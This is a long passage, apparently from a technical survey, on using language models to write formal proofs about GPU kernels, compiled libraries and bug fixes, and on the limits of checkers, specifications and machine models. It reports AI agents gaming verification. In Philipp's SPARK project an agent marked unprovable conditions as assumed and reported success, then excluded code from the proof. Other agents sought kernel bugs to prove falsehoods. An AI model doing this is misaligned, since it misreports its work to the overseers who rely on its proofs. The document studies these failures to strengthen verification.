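| Browne and colleagues | No races or invalid memory accesses | PyTorch's | 32-bit floating point |

### Volta: complete for a restricted class

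Volta executes each thread symbolically until the thread reaches a barrier, and records which memory locations the thread reads and writes. If two threads' accesses conflict, Volta reports a race. Otherwise it continues and eventually produces a formula for each output.

Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but Volta needs to follow only one. If there is no race, swapping neighbouring steps of different threads changes nothing, so every order leads to the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues proved this in Agda, another proof assistant.

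They then compare the formulas of two kernels. The version of softmax in FlashAttention, a fast method for a central step in language models, subtracts the largest input M from every number. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, because

e^(xᵢ − M) = e^(xᵢ) · e^(−M),

and the factor e^(−M) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The fast kernel finds M as it goes along and rescales its running total whenever M changes, so its code looks quite different from the simple version. Volta proves them equivalent from their low-level code alone.

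Volta took less than three minutes on each of its benchmarks, which include matrix multiplication and attention. It is sound, and it is complete for a defined class of kernels. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class is restricted to kernels whose thread count, array sizes, memory addresses and branch outcomes are all known in advance. Volta therefore rejects a kernel that takes a different branch for negative inputs, and a proof for lists of four numbers doesn't cover lists of five. Programmers often write machine-learning kernels for one fixed size, which makes these limits less restrictive.

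### ProofWright: safety without the right answer

ProofWright has a language model write the annotations that VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, needs for its proof. The annotations give each thread permissions to use memory. A thread needs full permission to write to a location but only a fraction of that permission to read it. The fractions for one location can't add up to more than 1, so no thread can write to a location while another is reading it.

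With this method, ProofWright proved that 74% of the generated kernels in the easiest level of KernelBench were memory-safe and free of races. These properties don't rule out computing the wrong function, as did the kernel in *KernelBench-Verified* that returned its input unchanged instead of computing ReLU.

ProofWright proved equivalence only for some element-wise kernels, in which each output depends on a single input. For those proofs, a language model translated the kernel into Rocq, so a mistake in the translation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong program. Browne and colleagues later replaced this step with an ordinary compiler, which supports fewer kernels but always translates the same code the same way.

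### LARK: nine production kernels and a race

LARK handles more complicated kernels. An ordinary program translates the kernel into a model in Lean, and LARK then proves three things:

1. No two threads conflict between barriers.
2. The long list of instructions behaves the same as a shorter version that a language model has organised into loops and segments.
3. The segments together compute what the PyTorch program computes.

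Language models write most of the proofs for the last two steps, and Lean checks everything. The theorem covers every input of the declared shape and type, regardless of what else is in memory when the kernel starts. A kernel therefore can't be proved correct if it gets the right answer only because an earlier run left that answer in memory.

One example is a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines. It copies a piece of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the pieces, and repeats this with the next pieces. If the programmer leaves out the barrier at the end of the loop, a thread may overwrite a piece that another thread is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test on a chip where the reads happen to finish in time. When LARK tries to prove that there are no races, it finds two threads that use the same memory cell, which shows where the barrier belongs. Adding that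 one instruction repairs the kernel, and the proof then succeeds.

On 12 kernels that each perform one operation, the open model GLM 5.3 proved ten correct in PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels correct in a harder set, where each kernel combines several operations. These proofs are expensive. Opus used an average of 107 million input tokens per kernel, and GLM used 315 million on the easier ones that it proved. GLM's failures on PTX came from running out of attempts or money, not from incorrect kernels, so they didn't settle whether those kernels were correct.

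Zhang and colleagues also ran LARK on ten kernels from software for running and training language models, and it verified nine. But the researchers had to adapt the kernels first, and for nine of the ten the changes affected the meaning, for instance by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits. The theorems are about the adapted kernels, so someone has to judge whether each change matters for the original.

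The tenth kernel computes softmax in llm.c, a small training program. One of its threads reads a memory cell that another thread may be writing to, with no barrier between them. The thread then discards the value, so the race does not affect the output. LARK still rejects the kernel because it checks only which cells the threads use. The race is real and tests would miss it, but finding it is weaker evidence of LARK's practical value than finding a kernel that gives wrong answers would have been.

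### What exact arithmetic leaves open

Suppose one kernel adds 20 million ones in a single thread, and another has 1,000 threads add 20,000 ones each and then combines the results. Over the real numbers, both return 20,000,000, so a proof that they are equivalent is valid. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the second kernel still returns 20,000,000, but the first stops at 16,777,216, which is 16% too low.

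Volta also proves the simple softmax kernel equivalent to the FlashAttention version even though they can give different results when a number overflows. If all four inputs are 100, the simple kernel computes e¹⁰⁰, which exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, so the processor stores infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives NaN. The FlashAttention version subtracts 100 from each input first and correctly returns 0.25 for all four. Relying on the proof to replace the FlashAttention version with the simple one could therefore break a working program.

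LARK's theorems have the same gap. They also don't cover writes outside the arrays the program has reserved, because LARK's model gives every kernel unlimited memory. On a real GPU, such a write can damage other data.

Tests can cover part of what is missing. LARK runs each kernel on a GPU and checks that its output matches PyTorch's within a stated tolerance. This check works better after a proof, because once the proof has ruled out a missing step or a wrong index, a small difference in the output probably comes from rounding. But the check covers only some inputs, and LARK doesn't prove a bound on the rounding error.

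### Proofs about floating point itself

Browne and colleagues compare kernels with PyTorch programs over 32-bit floating-point numbers, including negative zero and NaN. A solver first tries to prove that the two are equivalent, and a language model takes over if the solver fails. VerCors separately checks that the kernel is safe. The team ran the system on 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five attempts each.

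| Model | Equivalence proved | Safety proved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The researchers chose problems that their translators could handle, so these rates don't apply to KernelBench as a whole. Many of the safety failures that the models later repaired came from missing annotations. In one matrix multiplication, for example, every memory access was already valid, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until the model stated the array sizes.

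The negative-zero fault mentioned earlier came from a kernel that ends with ReLU. Three successive attempts by Opus 5 returned −0 where PyTorch returns +0. Its next version was correct on every input, but the system couldn't prove it, and only a further rewrite passed. All five of GPT-5.6 Terra's attempts at softmax failed because of a similar fault. They computed the maximum with a library function that ignores NaN, while PyTorch's version passes NaN on. The difference could matter in practice, because a NaN is often a sign of an earlier error.

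The exponential function needs special treatment because its exact rounding depends on the hardware and the library. Browne and colleagues represent it by a symbol and assume nothing about that symbol in the proof. The proof for the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), succeeds because the kernel and the PyTorch program apply this symbol to the same number. When GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential in another kernel, the system treated it as a different symbol and rejected the kernel, and the model switched back.

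Requiring identical bits means that a kernel must match the order of each sum, so one that splits a long sum between threads would fail even if it were more accurate, as in the example with 20 million ones. Most optimisations reorder arithmetic, so this requirement rules out many of the ones people want in fast kernels. A proof that the result always stays within a certain distance of the exact answer would be more useful, but none of these four systems provides one.

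### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about much larger programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All of these libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each comes with short test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzzer runs them on huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project turned these tests into formal specifications automatically, after which Claude wrote proofs in Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test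 Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which can be written as

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proofs cover 239 test programs, about two per library, but not functions that those programs never call.

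The machine in these theorems is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs are about the compiled instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the C source correctly, and nobody has to rewrite old libraries in a language designed for verification.

OpenNET puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read them. But writing proofs like these used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

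### Repairing the libraries

If some input can crash a library, no valid proof that it is crash-free exists, but the failed proof attempt can point to the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

As with R2C2, a repaired program needs a new proof, in this case for the recompiled instructions. The guarantee applies only to the repaired version, so a computer with the old libexpat still has the overflow even if Rocq has accepted a proof for the new one.

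A fix to the source code helps everyone who compiles the library, including people whose processors the proofs don't cover.

### What a program can get wrong without crashing

Version B of `quarter` would pass this kind of check because it never crashes. So would a decompression program that ignores its input and exits without writing anything. Freedom from crashes helps security, since attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a program, but it is weak evidence that the output is right.

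Assertions in the test programs can strengthen the property. If a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof covers this round trip for every input in range. A compression function that copied its input unchanged would still pass, because the assertion doesn't check that the compressed data is smaller.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the errors that remain. A logic bug breaks the rules for how a program should behave. Developers often leave these rules unstated, and breaking them rarely causes a failure that automatic tools can detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

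A proof can rule out logic bugs if someone has written down what the code should do. Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, correctly implements RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, but it was possible because a standard already existed, and most of a typical program has no such standard.

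They also had Claude write an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. They tested it against CPython itself by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and according to OpenNET, the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

### The gap between the model and ordinary computers

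OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware as risks that the proofs leave open. Anthropic and Theorem also acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. Code compiled for those processors uses different instructions, so the RISC-V proofs don't apply to it. The proofs also don't show that the same C source will work on x86 or Arm, because a program with undefined behaviour may work on one processor and fail on another.

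The proofs also use musl, a small version of the standard C library, while most Linux systems use the larger glibc. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that a simple C program goes through about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl. The musl function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 branches on RISC-V, while the glibc version used on the project's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

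Leip's team nevertheless proved a theorem in Lean about a complete x86 program with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They believe it is the first such proof to be published. Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but a crash during startup is still possible. The proof also assumes one processor model, a single thread and no dynamic linking. The team had started only about six weeks earlier, so they may soon remove some of these limits.

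### Size of code and strength of property

The proofs so far mostly follow a pattern in which larger programs get weaker guarantees.

| Project | Typical size | Property |
|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 13 lines of C | The Rust version refines the compiled C version |
| LARK | One GPU kernel | The output equals PyTorch's in exact arithmetic |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 18,000 instructions | The program exits without crashing on inputs under 64 MB |

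One likely reason is that freedom from crashes means the same thing for every library, so one method can produce 239 specifications without anyone studying what the libraries are for. The other is that the proofs can ignore much of what the program computes. If a function looks up a value in a table of 256 entries, a safety proof only has to show that the position is between 0 and 255. A proof that the function returns the right answer also depends on what the table contains and why.

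*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) is an important exception to this pattern. It reports proofs about libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for 64-bit Arm. The researchers' agents proved security properties of the protocol itself, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. A program could violate forward secrecy without ever crashing. The researchers didn't have to modify the library, and Lean checked about 6.5 million lines of proof.

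Signal is an unusually good candidate because cryptographers have spent years working out what such a protocol should guarantee. For ordinary software, someone has to do that work first. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. Even for Signal, the 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, and Lean can't check whether these match what people intended.

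## What must still be trusted after a proof has been checked?

For libsignal, people still have to judge the specifications, but nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues for this division of work in general. A language model may write nonsense, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. People could then stop reading model-written code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

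The argument needs three premises:

1. The specification captures what people want the program to do.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. The program runs on a machine that behaves as the proof assumes.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be right for its premises to hold. For low-level code, this includes the specification, the proof checker and the formal model of how the machine runs the code. Kleppmann expects getting the specification right to become the main difficulty. The checker seems nearly settled in his account, because it is "a small amount of code that is itself verified". He doesn't discuss the machine model.

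### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that its output be in order:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j].

If the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker would be right to accept the proof. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the routine could return a list of zeros of that length. The specification also needs to require that every value appear in the output exactly as often as in the input.

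A claim can also be true only because its conditions never apply. The statement "if x is both positive and negative, `quarter` returns 7" is true because no such x exists. Researchers in formal verification call this vacuity, a usage that *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces to 2001. Vacuity can be hard to spot in a long theorem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that a model had translated into Lean. The translation passed a check of its meaning, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would have followed. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

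### What "99.1% verified" measured

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which a model solves programming problems in Dafny and a tool then translates the result into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of the 164 HumanEval problems ten times, and Dafny's verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. The accepted programs differed greatly in their `ensures` clauses, which list what must be true of a function's result.

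| `ensures` clauses in the program | Share of accepted programs |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| Some, but none refers to the separate specification | 3.4% |
| At least one refers to the separate specification | 1.9% |

For the programs in the first row, the verifier proved properties such as that every loop ends, but nothing general about the answers. The expected answers were in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and tests only when the program runs.

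The paper's main comparison is between 99.1% and 1.9%, but the 1.9% measures only whether a clause names something defined in the specification. A program with the clause `ensures r == 2 * x` doesn't count, although the clause fixes the result exactly, while one that names a condition defined as `true` counts even though that condition requires nothing. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also point out that the example in the original system's prompt has no `ensures` clause, so the model may have copied its form. The 94.7% is more informative, because a program without an `ensures` clause has no proved result, however one words specifications.

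Most of the programs worked anyway. Of all 1,640 attempts, 92.6% passed the basic tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set. These test results are the main evidence that the programs worked, and the verifier's approval added little to that evidence.

The researchers' own system, VCG, rejects any component whose clauses don't refer to the specification. With Rust as the target language, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of problems, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures could come from faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and others from specifications that are too loose. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list, a specification that accepts any non-negative number lets a program return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

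### Two faults that 49,280 proofs missed

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports a larger project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proofs. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 conditions generated from the software. The proofs cover the computed result for a few components, such as the AES cipher. For the network protocols and the encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, they cover only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array.

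One of these schemes, FrodoKEM, encodes a message by packing its bits into a table of numbers. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version. Every proof succeeded, and so did the official tests for the smallest version, but those for the larger versions exposed the fault. The proofs for FrodoKEM didn't cover what the encoder computes. Philipp calls the case a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "missing" would be more accurate than "wrong".

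The second fault was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Each side computes its keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Connecting two copies of the agent's program would not have revealed the fault, because both would have computed the same wrong keys.

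The agent also cheated by marking some conditions it couldn't prove with `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove take them as true, and then reporting success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp forbade this, the agent used another setting to exclude whole pieces of code from the proof. Banning that setting outright wasn't practical because code that handles network connections legitimately needs it.

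The proofs are still useful despite these failures. The FrodoKEM implementation and its proof took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to produce a similar implementation with the same kind of proof. But the official tests and the connection to OpenSSH checked things that the proofs couldn't.

### The Lean bug of July 2026

The second premise failed publicly on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. The proof was nevertheless invalid, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel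 Soundness Bug #14576*.

Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees. When one type appears inside another like this, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If none of the type's data used a parameter, the helper type left it out and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression in that parameter's place and get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Any claim follows from `False`, so the bug allowed a "proof" of anything, including that version B divides correctly.

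On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and the corrected version is dated the same day (Lean, 2026).

De Moura names no genuine theorem that depended on the bug. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary proofs before the kernel sees them, catches the malformed expression. To trigger the bug, someone has to write a program that sends the expression straight to the kernel, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A deliberate exploit, however, could meet all four conditions that Liao and colleagues set for Trivet's proofs.

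Nanoda failed because of an unrelated bug. It did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but the Collatz file contained an expression that got past both checkers. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug shortly before, so the current version would have rejected the file.

AI tools have since made such bugs much easier to find. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) released a fix for a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports three more soundness issues found through AI testing, one of which an OpenAI agent used to construct two separate proofs of `False`.

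Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem. A bug in a function that extracts pieces of text caused this.

### Do more checkers help?

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers help much. Two days after the fix, Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted, and nanoda, one such checker, had just missed one. Paulson recommends smaller kernels instead. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, while systems such as HOL Light derive such rules from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't lead to a contradiction.

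De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI model to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these were bugs that researchers had gone looking for, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem. One can't simply multiply the two checkers' error rates, because someone who knows a bug in each can build a single proof that exploits both, as the Collatz file shows.

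A more direct remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. According to the proof, everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds, so Mathlib's theorems don't depend on a bug like the one in July. People also used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

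Kleppmann's description of the checker as verified code therefore became true for Lean about ten months after the essay appeared. Some trust is still necessary, because the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and Lean's compiler and supporting software could introduce an error when con-leche runs. To reduce this risk, Lean also includes a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. The same compiler error is unlikely to occur in both languages.

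Lean's logic could itself be contradictory, but this is a much smaller worry. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory, extended with axioms for certain very large infinite sets, is consistent. A contradiction in that extended theory would affect far more than software.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent that couldn't prove a theorem look for a kernel bug instead without being asked to. Philipp's agent had much easier ways to cheat, and a pipeline should block those first.

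### Solver bugs and certificates

Guess & Sketch, LLMSBT and Alive2 all rely on the solver Z3, which is far larger than a proof assistant's kernel. Anyone can check a counterexample from Z3 by running the code on it, but no such test is available when Z3 reports that none exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) notes that Z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs. Such a bug could cause a translator to accept wrong code.

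The remedy is for the solver to write down its reasoning as a certificate, which a second, much simpler program checks. Philipp gives a small example with two variables, x and y, that can each be true or false. The solver has to show that these four conditions can't all hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. Step 5 adds the conclusion "x" and cites conditions 1 and 2. To check it, the checker assumes x is false. Condition 1 then makes y true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true. Step 6 cites step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, which violates condition 4, so the four conditions cannot all be true. Finding such steps can require a huge search, but checking them requires no search, so the checker can be small enough to verify.

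The same method works for machine arithmetic, because a solver can turn each bit of a number into a true-or-false variable. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write certificates and build verified checkers for them. Most certificate formats have two checkers, one developed in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and one in Rust. The checkers certified all 3,726 of Z3's answers for 20 Rust packages. The packages were the project's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the success rate on other people's software could be lower. A checker may also reject a correct certificate, which leaves the question open, as a timeout does.

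The project found soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, and in three existing certificate checkers. One solver produced valid proofs, but they refuted a different problem from the one the user had given it. A certificate is therefore useful only if the checker reads the original problem directly.

Philipp also planted defects to attack the system. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools around them, which keep agents from changing specifications or hiding assumptions, let attacks through in six places that Philipp then fixed. An earlier test had exposed a simpler gap, where swapping the instructions that report success and failure would produce a checker that still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The parts that must still be trusted include the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the programs that read input files, and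 the human review of the specifications.

### The model of the machine

A proof about instructions needs a mathematical description of what each instruction does, and this description can be wrong. R2C2 depends on such a description of LLVM IR, and the proofs about 123 libraries depend on one of RISC-V. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system, on RISC-V and found 13 bugs. Eleven were in the operating system and its programs, one was in the standard formal description of the processor, and one was in the Lean translation of that description.

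The last bug concerned conditions of the form "A and B". The Lean version of the processor description carried out B even when A was false, when it should have stopped at A. If A checks whether a program may access some memory and B writes to it, the write would happen even when access is forbidden. The agent discovered the error while moving its proofs from Rocq to Lean. As with checkers, a second version of the processor description helps catch such errors, and so does comparing the description with a physical chip, as Chen and colleagues did for Elevator.

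Proofs about source code leave the compiler to be trusted. Philipp's SPARK proofs are about Ada programs, but computers run the machine code that GCC makes from them, and GCC has not been proved correct. If GCC miscompiles the AES cipher, the encryption can be wrong even though the proof is still valid. Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler, but they assume that the instruction descriptions are correct. Both kinds of proof also assume that the hardware works, since a memory chip that turns a 0 into a 1 can make any verified program return the wrong answer.

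Timing leaks can occur even when the software and hardware do exactly what the proof assumes. For example, a function that compares a password with the correct one might stop at the first wrong character. It always returns the right answer, but an attacker who measures how long it takes can guess the password one character at a time. Programmers avoid this by making the function examine every character. The definition of equivalence used for translations ignores speed, so an optimiser could replace the safe version with the leaky one and still pass the solver's check. Philipp tested the encryption code for such leaks with two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and made the agent fix anything they found. These tests can miss a leak that they don't trigger.

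### Testing the specification

A specification should reject wrong programs, so one way to test it is to write some. For `quarter`, let q be the result. A plausible specification is that 4q differs from x by at most 3:

|x − 4q| ≤ 3.

Two incorrect versions of the code each differ from the correct one by a single number. Version A shifts by 1 instead of 2, so it returns 4 for x = 8. The difference between x and 4q is then 8, so the specification rejects version A. Version B adds 0 instead of 3, so it returns −1 for x = −1. The difference is then 3, which the specification accepts, and it accepts version B for every other input too. To rule out version B, the specification must also require that the remainder x − 4q not have the opposite sign to x. With this condition added, the specification accepts only the correct answer.

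Some changed programs still meet the specification because they are still correct. For example, if the code adds 3 to zero as well as to negative numbers, then for zero it computes 3 shifted right by 2, which is still 0. Someone therefore has to inspect the changed programs that pass, or settle for a specification that rejects most of the changed programs.

Other tests compare a specification with known answers or with another specification. VeriContest's test, which Vempaty and colleagues also used, turns the specification into a program and checks that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. *VerusEval* (2026) checks whether a model's specification and a trusted one imply each other, so it works only where a trusted one exists. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) rejects proved specifications that cover only safety, and would have flagged the FrodoKEM specification. Human-written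 specifications fail such tests too, and Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing* reports that automatic tests found about 10% of those in widely cited collections to be too weak.

### What SWE-Proof audits

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, combine many of these checks. They start from 500 real bug reports in Python projects, each with a known fix. For each report, an agent writes a formal specification, a version of the fix in a language that a verifier can handle, and a proof. It doesn't verify the existing functions that the fix calls, but summarises them as assumptions. The main checks are:

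| What could be wrong | Check |
|---|---|
| The specification allows the original bug | The code from before the fix must fail verification |
| It allows similar bugs | Most copies of the fix with one changed operator must fail |
| It allows other wrong code | Models try to write wrong code that passes |
| It rejects correct behaviour | Models look for inputs on which it disagrees with the fixed code |
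| An assumption about an existing function is false | The real function runs on random and chosen inputs |
| The verified version differs from the Python code | Both run on at least 100,000 inputs |

One of the bugs cut off part of a plot because the software miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The specification requires every point to lie inside a rectangle and each side of the rectangle to touch a point. Without the second condition, an enormous rectangle containing all the points would satisfy the specification.

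Ma and colleagues then gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test still had a counterexample. Providing a correct formal specification raised the share of bugs the model resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed the audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

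The paper also reports that the audit rejected the specifications for 92% of unresolved bugs and 51% of resolved ones. These figures can't describe the same set as the 56%, because they imply that more than half of all the specifications failed. The difference between the two groups still suggests that better specifications are associated with better fixes.

SWE-Proof can't prove that the verified version matches the Python code. For two of its three verification methods, the comparison in the last row uses a Python version that an agent wrote, which Ma and colleagues consider the weakest part of their guarantee.

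### Is a specification easier to review than code?

Kleppmann argues for reviewing specifications because they are much quicker to write than proofs. The verified operating system kernel seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C. A specification can also stay the same when the code changes. If a compiler developer rewrites `quarter` ten times, the reviewer has to read its specification, `x / 4`, only once.

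Experts can spot some specification mistakes at a glance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version also allows 0, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Even if no expert noticed, the false statement could have no valid proof. The checker therefore offers some protection against specifications that demand too much, but none against specifications that demand too little.

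The strongest objection to relying on a short specification is that it packs the difficulty into fewer lines. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that each line of a specification probably takes more thought than a line of code. Programmers also work out what they want while writing the code, and they lose that chance if a model writes it. The 10% figure in *Proofs and Intuitions* shows that published specifications written by people can be too weak, and a missing condition is hard to notice because there is no faulty line to look at.

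Specifications can also be long. A Xena post describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 recent OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean could easily assume so.

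The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Kleppmann compares specifications with proofs, which are nearly always longer, but a reviewer's alternative to reading the specification is reading the code. For a small function, the specification and the code can be about equally long. The specification for the plot's boundaries, for example, isn't much shorter than the fix. An experiment would help settle the question if it hid the same faults in specifications and in code, and counted how many of them reviewers found in each.

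The case for reviewing specifications is much stronger for translated code, because the source program is already the specification and nobody has to write or read 5,600 lines of definitions. Reviewers still have to approve any restrictions on the inputs. When a specification is newly written, they may do better by judging examples of what it allows than by reading formulas.
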